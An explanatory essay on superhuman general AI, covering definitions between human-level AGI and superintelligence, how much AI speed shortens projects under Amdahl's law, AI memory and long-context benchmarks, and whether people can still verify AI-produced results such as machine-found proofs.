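# Superhuman general AI: speed, memory and scale beyond human teams, and whether people can still check the results

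## What superhuman general AI means and where it sits between human level and superintelligence

Superhuman general AI is AI that reasons about as well as a human expert but gets more done than a team of experts because it thinks faster, holds more in memory and runs in many copies. For example, an AI no cleverer than a good software engineer could work day and night, remember everything in the project file and run as a thousand copies. An engineer works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a thousand copies thinking at an ordinary human pace would put in the hours of about 4,200 engineers. If the project divides well among them, which many projects do not, they could finish in a month what would take a department of fifty people about seven years.

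Superhuman general AI falls between human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence) and superintelligence. Human-level AGI does most cognitive tasks about as well as a human, by which some writers mean the median person and others an expert. Superintelligence far exceeds even large groups of human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The intermediate regime is the period, or the range of capability, in which an AI already outperforms expert teams through speed, memory and numbers but is not yet a superintelligence.

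AI between human level and superintelligence has no agreed name or boundaries. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, counted 101 definitions for 69 terms coined for advanced AI, and writers use the same words for different things. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, "super-human general-purpose AI" means a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and superintelligence comes after it. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses nearly the same phrase for superintelligence itself. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), has a milestone called "top-human-expert-dominating AI" for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually everything. "Human level" is also hard to define,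 because people differ enormously in any given skill, as the *Keep the Future Human* chapter points out, and an AI can be far better than all of them at arithmetic while it lags behind at something else.

### Bostrom's three forms

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms, summarized here from their entries on the Effective Altruism Forum. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

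A thousand tireless copies of an AI engineer are a small-scale version of Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence. They do not vastly outperform every existing organisation, because large companies already employ more than 4,200 engineers. Faster chips would add the speed form, but the copies would still lack the quality form. Bostrom's scheme has no separate form for memory. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to his chapter, lists memory among the hardware advantages of digital minds, along with components some ten million times faster than neurons.

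Making a mind faster has a different effect from adding more minds. In the guide's example of searching for a fact on the internet, a person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Extra minds help when the work can be split into parts and the communication between those parts doesn't cancel the gain.

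Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, doubted that enough speed could turn into quality. He called a human-equivalent mind on a faster clock "weak superhumanity" and distinguished it from "strong superhumanity", which is deeper and hard to describe. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand dog years, would ever arrive at a human insight. The comparison is a little unfair to an expert-level AI, because a dog could never do mathematics, whereas minds at the level of human experts, given enough of them and enough time, have produced all the science there is. According to the reading group's summary, Bostrom thinks the three forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach". Fast or numerous minds cannot immediately do what a better mind does, but they could work towards building one. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a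 short essay that shares its title with his later book, guessed that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more than processing power and memory. On that view, the intermediate regime is a stage on the way to something else, and it lacks the better architectures and algorithms that may matter most.

### Where the boundaries run

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They use "superintelligence" to mean at least a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and does so perhaps ten times faster or more. The experts are limited to the technology and textbooks of 2010, because otherwise the bar would rise with every new tool, and in the extreme case the experts could spend their ten years building a superintelligence and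 let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues briefly note that a system performing at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks lies between the two, though it could arguably be called a form of superintelligence too.

The boundary between superhuman general AI and superintelligence is porous, because running more copies of a model can supply the hours of work that superintelligence is meant to match. Ten thousand experts working for ten years supply 100,000 expert-years, and an AI ten times as fast has to deliver the equivalent in one year. An instance, meaning one running copy of a model, that works round the clock at human pace supplies about 4.2 expert-years per year, so some 24,000 instances would match the hours. That number is plausible. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI had some ten thousand software agents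 produce a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in eighty-eight hours.

Matching the hours does not guarantee matching the results, because many problems cannot be split 24,000 ways and a superintelligence has to win at virtually all of them. But the DeepMind definition does not require any single instance to be cleverer than an expert, and Genewein and colleagues expressly allow for a superintelligence made up of millions of instances. An AI could therefore, in principle, move from the intermediate regime to superintelligence just by running more copies. The AI Futures Project's definition seems to exclude this. It requires a superintelligence to lead the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, and more copies of the same expert do not obviously widen a lead over individuals.

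The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, a t-AGI is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t for the task. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at exam papers and short articles, and a one-month AGI at founding a company or writing an operating system. Ngo extends the scale to groups with the (t,n)-AGI, which beats any group of n humans who work together on a task for time t. The AI in the opening example might be roughly a (seven years, 50)-AGI, if it were as good at everything else as at software. Here t is the time the people get, not the month the AI needs. Ngo pictures superintelligence as a (one year, eight billion)-AGI. That is nominally thousands of times more human labour than Genewein and colleagues require, though most of those people would add nothing to any one problem.

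Ngo's scale suits the intermediate regime because it leaves open how the AI outperforms people. Ngo deliberately sets aside how many copies run and for how long. The scale's weakness is that the length of a task can be hard to define. A commenter on the post pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten can answer some questions in string theory within a second, using intuitions that took many years to build, and it is unclear whether answering them is a one-second task. Ngo replied that the learning counts as part of the task. A month of original research is a one-month task, and quizzing the researcher afterwards on exactly what that month taught them is not a fair comparison. This matters for teams on long projects because much of what an AI has to match is what the members learned before the timed task began.

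Steve Newman's essay *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was current, has the name closest to "intermediate regime" but covers a somewhat different idea. It is about the point at which AI begins to modestly exceed human ability at almost all economically meaningful tasks. Newman's AI reasons slightly better than people do, and the essay's main argument is that a slight advantage has a large effect on a big project. A planner who needs twice as many steps, and twice as long for each step, takes four times as long overall, and large projects have more than two layers at which such factors multiply.

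Newman illustrates this with an old puzzle in which a fly shuttles between two approaching bicycles until they meet. One can find the distance it flies by adding up an infinite series of ever-shorter trips, or by noticing that the bicycles meet after an hour, so a fly travelling at 15 miles an hour covers 15 miles. An observer timing the solvers would learn only that one was faster, which makes it hard to tell Newman's AI from a merely quick one by its output.

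Newman also lists advantages that don't depend on intelligence. AIs do not tire, they may be able to share memories directly, and a team of AIs that relies on one member's expertise can copy that member. Newman guesses that these advantages might make AIs several times more productive than people of equal intelligence and experience. Superhuman general AI has these advantages without being more intelligent than people.

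### Outperforming a team and losing the ability to check

An AI crosses one threshold when it outperforms a human team on a complex project, and another when the people who receive its work can no longer check whether it is correct and does what they asked. An AI can cross either threshold without crossing the other, so people who cannot do the work themselves may still be able to judge it.

People can lose the ability to check an AI's work well before it outperforms their best team, because even mediocre output can be too much to review if there is enough of it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which deals with research partnerships between people and AI, describes this as partly a problem of capacity, since evaluating AI contributions may take more expertise, attention and cognitive capacity than a researcher has available, particularly when the outputs are long or depend on one another.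 Even an experienced researcher can lose track of which statements came from evidence and which from an AI's suggestion. These problems can arise even when no idea is too hard for the researcher. If one reviewer could keep up with ten engineers, the thousand copies would still need 420 reviewers. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question how humans could steer groups of agents whose output no human can take in as a whole.

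Even when an AI outdoes every human team, people can still check its results if there is an easy way to test them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's model. Mathematicians had failed to solve this foundational problem since the nineteenth century. The proof consists of roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof checker that mechanically tests every step. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared its "full confidence" in the proof a day later. Few results can be tested this way, so anyone forecasting how long people can keep checking results has to specify the kind of work.

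Between human level and superintelligence, a human expert could in principle follow any single step of an AI's reasoning, so checking fails when there are too many steps. With a superintelligence, it could also fail because the steps are too difficult. This distinction blurs at the extremes, where quantity alone can make a proof unreadable. Gamburd distinguishes unreadable proofs from those that are merely unread, and puts OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof with the unread ones. As far as Gamburd knew, nobody had been through all of it, but somebody presumably could. A proof becomes unreadable when it has too many cases and cross-connections for one human lifetime, or when its architecture is too alien. Enough copies of an expert-level AI could produce a proof that is too large to read without its architecture being alien.

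### Correctness and understanding

Thanks to Lean, mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they do not yet know why. Gamburd describes enlightenment as the moment when one sees "not merely that a thing is so, but why", and observes that for three centuries mathematicians hardly needed to distinguish the two, since a deep theorem could only come from a human mind that had understood it.

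Correctness has two parts. A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to establish that the statement is the one the author claims to have proved. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) stresses that no tool does this second part, so if the formal statement is a different theorem, the checker's result is correct only for that theorem. In the Riemann case, the reviewers examined this match first. *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, explains that they could use an expert-reviewed definition of the hypothesis from Lean's main library.

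Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics. Flawed attempts at proofs have sometimes taught mathematicians a great deal. They also cite the philosopher Rav, who imagined an oracle that rules on the truth or falsity of any mathematical proposition. Rav thought such an oracle would ruin mathematics, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while looking for proofs. Defenders of what philosophers call the Standard View, by contrast, hold that a proof justifies a theorem only if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal derivation. The two camps partly have different users in mind. The oracle would serve an engineer who needs to know whether a control program can ever enter a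 forbidden state quite well, but it would be much less useful to a mathematician who wants to solve the next problem.

The Navier–Stokes proof left mathematicians in roughly that second position. Those interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that it was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Mathematicians can come to understand a proof later, though. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Superinteressante reports that within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page. Mathematicians can also understand a proof before anyone has checked the details. Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked with Alpöge and with machine assistance on a related fluid problem, explained the main ideas of their proof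 to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call, which is long enough to see how a proof works but far too short to verify it.

People may still be able to check results that they can no longer understand. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) therefore treats two problems separately: how to trust proofs that nobody can inspect, and how to understand results that nobody can fully read. It also warns that mathematicians might rubber-stamp lists of machine proofs. The risk is greater outside mathematics. Reviewers who accept a program because it passed its tests, without knowing how it works, will find it hard to notice if the tests left out something the customer needed.

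## Thinking speed and how much it shortens a project

Leading AI models write roughly 15 to 40 times as fast as an expert typist and read thousands of times as fast as a person. Most projects will speed up far less, because a model may need many more steps than a person to solve the same problem. Even when it doesn't, programs still have to run, experiments have to finish and people have to make decisions.

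### How a language model spends its time

Language models process input faster than they produce output. They work in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The whole input is available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. Output comes one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the ones before it. For each one, the hardware has to fetch the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, from memory and run the calculation again. Genewein and colleagues note that as models grow, moving data can take more time than anything else.

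Reasoning models also write a good deal of intermediate text, usually called thinking, before they answer. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced, has five effort settings that control how much thinking it does. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found that the model's answer begins after about 3 seconds at the lowest setting and after 200 seconds at the highest (*GPT-6 Astra*).

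A model that works as an agent, carrying out a task with software tools, spends time waiting as well. It writes a command, waits while the program runs, reads the result and writes the next command. Each call to the model has to wait for the previous one to finish, so the delays add up, as Journal du Net explained in *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026). The total comes to:

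time = reading + (tokens written ÷ tokens per second) + waiting for tools

Suppose an agent repairs a program in 100 turns. In each turn it spends 10 seconds writing 500 tokens, at 50 tokens per second, and then waits 30 seconds for a set of tests to run. The repair takes about 67 minutes, with 1,000 seconds of writing and 3,000 seconds of waiting. Reading adds little time. A model that wrote twice as fast would still need 58 minutes.

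Published timings can leave out the time an agent spends waiting for its tools. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* calculates the time per task by dividing the number of output tokens by the output speed. That is a fair way to compare models, but it understates how long an agent with slow tools takes to finish.

### Human and AI rates

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements spanning most of a century and estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An advanced typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each letter carries only about one bit and the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

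The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a person hits but not how hard they hit it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain-computer interfaces, describes the quantity as how much uncertainty about the outcome a person can eliminate per second.

The number stays low even in tasks that involve hardly any movement, so slow fingers are not the main reason for it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the record holder took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits per second. A player of Twenty Questions who picks one of a million things in a few seconds is no faster. Zheng and Meister suggest that typing through a brain implant might at best become as fast as talking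 on the phone.

Ten bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the rate varies by task. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28–45. They count five letters per word and one bit per letter, so that reading rate is about 340 to 540 words a minute. At that speed, a 90,000-word book takes about three to four and a half hours. Genewein and colleagues write that current models can take in several books in seconds.

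The gap in writing speed is much smaller. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from September 2026, writes 62 tokens per second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* lists 52 tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 104 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The table converts these speeds to words at three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English.

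| Activity | Measured rate | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typing | 10 bits/s | 120 |
| Narrating for an audience | 13 bits/s | 160 |
| Human reading | 28–45 bits/s | about 340–540 |
| GPT-6 Astra writing | 45–49 tokens/s | about 2,000–2,200 |
| Claude Opus 5 writing | 52 tokens/s | about 2,300 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 writing | 62 tokens/s | about 2,800 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra writing | 104 tokens/s | about 4,700 |

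All four models write several times faster than people can read, so a person could not keep up with the full output of a single instance, even if every sentence were easy to read.

### Why tokens per second is not thinking speed

How quickly a model finishes a task also depends on how much it writes. GPT-6 Astra writes at nearly the same speed at every effort setting, but according to Artificial Analysis it takes 3.1 minutes per task at the lowest setting and 19.2 minutes at the highest, where it writes about five times as much text.

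The model's speed advantage over people can disappear by Zheng and Meister's measure. Suppose GPT-6 Astra thinks for 200 seconds at its highest setting and then writes a 500-word answer in 15 seconds. It has produced about 2,500 bits of English in 215 seconds, or about 12 bits per second, which is roughly a typist's rate. But the comparison favors the typist, who was only copying text that someone else had composed.

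Newer models don't reliably need fewer steps. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office-type work, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 took an average of 103 turns and 36 minutes per task at its highest setting, while its predecessor Opus 4.8 took 55 turns and 24 minutes. Each turn was a little shorter, about 21 seconds instead of 26, but Opus 5 took nearly twice as many. In contrast, OpenAI reports that its newer model was faster and scored higher on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. In simulated timings, GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

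A long time per task also doesn't mean that a model is good. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed Solar Pro 4, a model from the Korean company Upstage, at 63.5 minutes per task with a score of 14. Beam 1.0, from the company Reflection, took 1.9 minutes and scored 18.

Tokens can't be reliably converted into human thoughts. An expert may see at a glance what a model takes several pages to work out, and sometimes the reverse will be true. *Intermediate Superintelligence* retells a well-known story about the puzzle of the fly and the two bicycles, which can be solved with a short trick or by summing an infinite series. When the mathematician John von Neumann answered at once, the disappointed questioner assumed he had heard the trick before. Von Neumann replied that he had summed the series. He was fast enough to use the longer method and still finish first, and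 an AI could be too. The comparison that matters is how long a person and an AI each take to solve the same problem equally well.

### What speed costs

Customers can pay for extra speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers the same model with up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second, though the wait for the first token stays about the same. For Claude Opus 5.5, fast mode costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, twice the standard prices of $4 and $20 that Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. OpenAI's *Fast mode* for GPT-5.6 Sol also costs twice the standard rate.

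Faster output costs more partly because of how companies share chips among customers. Each time a chip fetches a model's parameters, it can use them to write one token for each of many customers. Serving fewer customers at a time shortens each one's wait but spreads the chip's cost over fewer tokens. Anthropic has not explained how its fast mode works.

A customer can also get speed by choosing a smaller model, which is faster because the hardware has less to fetch for each token but is usually less capable. GPT-5.6 Terra writes twice as fast as Claude Opus 5, but Artificial Analysis scores it 57 against Opus's 63 in the same comparison. Neither company publishes its model's size, so size may not fully explain these differences.

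More computing power can be used to run one fast instance or several ordinary ones. Genewein and colleagues call the first depth and the second breadth. A fast instance of Opus 5.5 writes 2.5 times as much per hour as a standard one and currently costs twice as much per token, so an hour of it costs as much as an hour of five standard instances. Together the five write twice as much text as the fast one, but they finish a task sooner only if it splits into at least three equal parts that don't depend on each other. If each step needs the result of the one before, only one of the five can work at a time.

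Running one instance faster has become much cheaper relative to running more instances. When Anthropic introduced fast mode in February 2026, it charged up to six times the standard rate for the same gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. At that rate, one fast instance cost as much as fifteen ordinary ones. Anthropic advised customers to use the standard speed for long autonomous runs, which makes sense if nobody is waiting for the result but less sense for a company racing its competitors.

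### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes time T, and a share p of that time goes on work that an AI can do s times as fast. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The new duration is:

(1 − p)T + pT/s

Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the speed-up S of the whole project:

S = T / ((1 − p)T + pT/s) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. He made the argument in 1967 about the limits of adding processors to a computer, but it applies to anything that speeds up only part of a job.

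If people spend 90 days of a 100-day project thinking and 10 days waiting, p = 0.9. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast finishes the thinking in 1.8 days, but the waiting still takes 10, so the project lasts 11.8 days and is about 8.5 times as fast. If the AI thought 500 times as fast, the project would take 10.2 days. Even infinitely fast thought would leave the 10 days of waiting, so no value of s can make this project more than ten times as fast. Once s has reached 50, halving the wait would cut the project to 6.8 days, a much larger saving than another tenfold increase in thinking speed would bring.

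Here p is a share of elapsed time, not of labour. A computation might take up half of a project's elapsed time while the team spends very few paid hours watching it. Estimates of p based on timesheets therefore tend to overstate how much a faster thinker would shorten the project.

*Intermediate Superintelligence* gives everyday examples of work with a low p: an assembly line worker can't move faster than the line, and a customer support agent can't converse faster than the customer. Pure mathematics has a high p because it needs no laboratory and hardly any equipment beyond the computers that do the thinking, so it is unsurprising that AI has produced some of its most impressive results there.

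### A research project with experiments

Most research falls between the two. For example, a team's project to build an AI model that predicts the properties of new materials might take 200 days, with no two activities overlapping. The team spends 120 days reading, planning, writing code, analysing data and writing up the results. Training runs, in which computers adjust the model's parameters to fit the data, take 40 days. Laboratory tests of the predicted materials take 30. People spend the other 10 days making decisions, such as approving the budget and checking the results.

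The numbers are invented, but they show what happens when an AI thinks 50 times as fast as the team. The last column assumes that the AI also thinks five times as much as the team did, and that this halves the time the experiments take.

| Activity | Human team | AI, 50 times as fast | AI, 50 times as fast, with five times the thought and half the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and writing | 120 days | 2.4 days | 12 days |
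| Training runs | 40 days | 40 days | 20 days |
| Laboratory tests | 30 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| Human decisions | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Total | 200 days | 82.4 days | 57 days |
| Speed-up | – | 2.4 | 3.5 |

With p = 0.6, faster thinking alone can make the project at most 2.5 times as fast, and the AI in the middle column is already close to that limit. Going beyond it requires shortening the other 80 days, and people disagree about how much a fast thinker could shorten them.

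Genewein and colleagues give several reasons to expect the delays to persist. Chemical reactions take a certain amount of time, and heavy objects move slowly. New organisms and complex weather systems are too complicated to simulate precisely for long, so researchers have to observe the real ones. Even purely digital researchers thinking at superhuman speed have to run increasingly large experiments and wait for the results, although they wait less for simulations than for physical tests. A company can shorten a training run by using more chips, but the chips have to exchange data, which eventually becomes the bottleneck. The company also can't speed up the manufacture of better chips at will.

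But Genewein and colleagues also list a factor that works in the opposite direction. More capable AI might need fewer experiments, because it has better hypotheses and searches through them more efficiently. In the example, the extra thinking adds 9.6 days and the experiments take 70. The extra thinking therefore saves time overall if it shortens the experiments by more than about a seventh, which seems a modest requirement. A human team could not save time this way, because thinking five times as much would add 480 days.

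How much time AI could save depends on how often researchers overlook what they could learn from their existing data. According to *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a superintelligent AI might be about three times as productive as people at developing AI if progress consists mostly of small successes, each of which supplies the information for the next. If people routinely miss breakthroughs that the available data would support, it might be closer to a thousand times as productive. Its author, Steve Newman, suspects that we should be prepared for either.

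Newman uses Einstein's general theory of relativity as an example of what thought can do without new data. Physicists did not need the theory to explain the observations they had, and without Einstein they might not have found it until much later. But testing its prediction about the bending of starlight required a solar eclipse, so even an AI that thought of the theory in an afternoon would have had to wait for one. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, and astronomers could not test the prediction until the eclipse of May 1919.

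Newman's factor of a thousand also assumes an AI that is cleverer than people. Superhuman general AI has an expert's judgement and much more time to use it, but extra time has diminishing returns. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 43 at its lowest effort setting and 55 at the second highest, where it spends three times as long on each task. Doubling that time, to 19.2 minutes, adds two points. Genewein and colleagues think the performance of today's models plateaus fairly quickly as they get more time to think. If that remains true, five times as much thought may well halve the number of experiments, but fifty times as much will not remove the need for them.

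Besides forming better hypotheses, a fast thinker can save time by watching a training run as it happens and stopping it within minutes if it goes wrong, where a human team might not notice until after the weekend. While the run continues, it can plan what to do after each possible outcome. It can also look for avoidable delays. OpenAI's engineers used GPT-6 Astra to find out why sessions of Codex, the company's coding agent, were slow in a test environment. The cause was the way the software allocated memory. According to OpenAI, switching to another method cut the delay per turn by a factor of 25 but raised peak memory use by about 30%.

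Some delays are therefore physical and others come from bad engineering, and no general value of p covers both. The numbers in my materials example would be very different for a drug that needs a two-year trial in patients, or for a program whose tests run in a second.

As the other delays shrink, human decisions take up a larger share of a project's time. The 10 days they take are 5% of the original project and 18% of the one in the last column. If the AI could do without experiments, human decisions would take 10 of the remaining 22 days. There would then be little left to cut except the time people spend deciding and checking.

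## Memory: what AI systems hold in mind and what they lose

By late 2026, leading AI models could take in about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, at once, and the best could find almost any passage in that text when told what to look for. They were clearly worse at combining many scattered details. On jobs too long to fit within that limit, they also lost information when they summarised their earlier work, as a human team does when one member hands over to another.

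### Four kinds of memory

A model's general knowledge is in its weights, also called parameters, which the hardware fetches for each new token. During training the model predicts text over and over, and each error changes the weights slightly. Genewein and colleagues note that today's systems have already memorised large parts of the internet this way. But when a model answers from its weights, it generates a likely continuation rather than looking the fact up. It does this even if it never learned the fact, so a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one.

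Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a test of this kind of memory. The model answered questions on 41 subjects without access to sources. Mythos 5.1's net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.57. It therefore answered at least 57% of the questions correctly and may have got as many as 21% wrong. Because it declined fewer questions than its predecessor, it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Weights also go out of date. The model came out in September 2026, but its knowledge ends in June of that year.

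A model's context window holds its instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own thinking. The user or the surrounding software adds text to the window, and the model can use any of it to write the next token without a separate search. The window has a fixed size, so text that doesn't fit must be left out. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents on growing amounts of text, cut off the oldest part. A model can also overlook text that is still in the window.

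Files and search give an agent almost unlimited storage. The agent saves notes or documents outside its context window and later loads the ones it needs. This fails if the agent searches for the wrong thing. If a colleague recorded a fault as a "timeout", a simple word search for "server hangs" will not find it. The method also fails if the agent doesn't realise there is anything to search for.

Lasting learning means that what happened in past tasks changes how the system handles future ones. The change can be stored in the weights or in notes that the software loads into later sessions. New lessons can be wrong, and they can damage existing skills.

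### What people and teams remember

The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that human working memory, which holds what someone is thinking about at the moment, has room for only about four chunks. A chunk is anything familiar enough to treat as a unit, so the letters F, B and I are one chunk for an American reader and three for someone who has never heard of the FBI. Expertise makes chunks bigger. A chess master sees six pawns in a standard formation as one chunk, while a beginner sees each pawn separately.

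People also forget most of what they take in. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and found that relearning a list a day later took about two-thirds as much work as learning it the first time. People remember meaningful material for longer, but few engineers could recite code they wrote months earlier.

Teams get round these limits by spreading knowledge among their members. Each member knows some things in detail and knows whom to ask about the rest, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner called transactive memory. This works well until an expert leaves or nobody recognises that a problem is one to take to an expert.

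Comparing a model's context window of a million tokens with the four chunks a person can hold in working memory overstates the model's advantage. A lawyer with a file on the desk can also look up any page of it. The four chunks limit how many things the lawyer can relate to one another at a time, and models have a similar limit, even if nobody can state it in chunks. An engineer with ten years on a project also remembers why the code looks as it does, whereas a model without notes starts every session with no memory of earlier ones, though it can read the code extremely fast.

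### What changes when one worker can consult everything

Suppose a commercial dispute has produced a file of 2,500 pages with 300 words each, which just fits in a million-token window. At the human reading speeds given earlier, one lawyer could read it in 23 to 37 hours, but would struggle to remember page 212 by page 1,904. A firm in a hurry would give five lawyers 500 pages each.

Five lawyers divide a case file among themselves. On page 212, a witness states that the goods arrived on 3 March. On page 1,904, a maintenance log shows that the warehouse was closed that week. If each passage is equally likely to be in anyone's share, the chance that one lawyer reads both is one in five. If it takes three passages to see the contradiction, the chance falls to one in 25. Lawyers write summaries and hold meetings to share what they have read, but whoever reads the maintenance log has no reason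 to mention the closure, because it matters only to someone who knows about the delivery.

A model with the whole file in its context window can bring the two pages together without meetings or handovers. Reading the file costs about $4 at the standard price of Claude Opus 5.5, so the firm can afford to have the model reread it for every question. However, 2,500 pages make about 3.1 million pairs, and the model may not compare the two pages even when both are in its window.

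Large codebases don't fit into the window. At about ten tokens per line, a window of a million tokens holds 100,000 lines. Genewein and colleagues mention that Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, was ported from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That program would fill five windows. Anthropic reports that at the payments company Stripe, Claude Fable 5 carried out a migration across a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, work that would have taken a team over two months by hand. The Stripe code would fill about 500 windows, so the model must have relied on searches and other tools. Search suits a migration well because the code that needs changing usually has a recognisable form, so a program can list every place where it occurs.

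Tracing a fault is harder, since the cause may look nothing like the symptom. Anthropic's internal test CoBench gives a model the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood on a past date. The model must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, possibly because it ran shorter investigations. Even with access to everything the engineers had, it fell short of the 85% minimum that Anthropic would expect from a model that could replace its research staff.

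### How far "near-perfect recall" is true

AI systems can hold a long text in mind in the sense that they can find a passage the question describes. In the simplest test, the needle in a haystack, testers hide one sentence in a long unrelated text and ask for it. Chroma's *Context Rot*, which tested 18 models from 2025, points out that this mostly requires matching words. Even on simple tasks, those models became less reliable as the input grew. *SCOUT* (2026) warns that near-perfect needle scores create the illusion that models have mastered long texts.

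In a harder test, MRCR, a long conversation contains eight very similar requests and their answers, and the model has to reproduce one particular answer, such as the third. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). The table adds scores from the same article, from OpenAI and from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page.

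| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 66.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.5% | 98.1% |

OpenAI's models thus went from about a third to nearly everything between March and September.

Following a chain of facts is harder for models than finding a single fact. For the GraphWalks test, Anthropic fills the context window with links between meaningless labels. In one task, the model lists every label that links directly to a given one. In the other, it follows the links outwards and lists every label exactly a certain number of steps away. With a million tokens, Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, scored 97.5 out of 100 on direct links and 79.4 on chains, while GPT-5.5 scored 58.5 and 45.4. With 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 scored 99.96 on direct links and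 91.1 on chains.

Questions about a whole collection of documents are even harder. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) explains that the model has to identify the relevant passages, read each one correctly and combine them without error. If a model finds and reads each fact correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all of 100 facts right only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time. The relevant passages can also be harder to find. A question about a single fact tends to share words with the answer, while "Which suppliers have become less reliable?" may share no words with any of the hundred delivery notes that answer it. A model that misses six of those notes gets no sign that anything is missing.

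Measurements on more realistic documents fit this explanation:

- In *LongBench Pro* (2026), models averaged more than 80 points on basic retrieval, 57.72 on integrating scattered information and less than 49 on keeping track of a consistent state throughout a long text.
- In *CorpusQA* (2026), which poses questions about whole collections, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.19 at 128,000 tokens to 50.73 at a million.
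- In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), Qwen3 Coder's accuracy at combining information across documents fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 61% at 200,000. At that length another model, GLM 4.6, invented answers to nearly three-quarters of the questions about things that did not exist.

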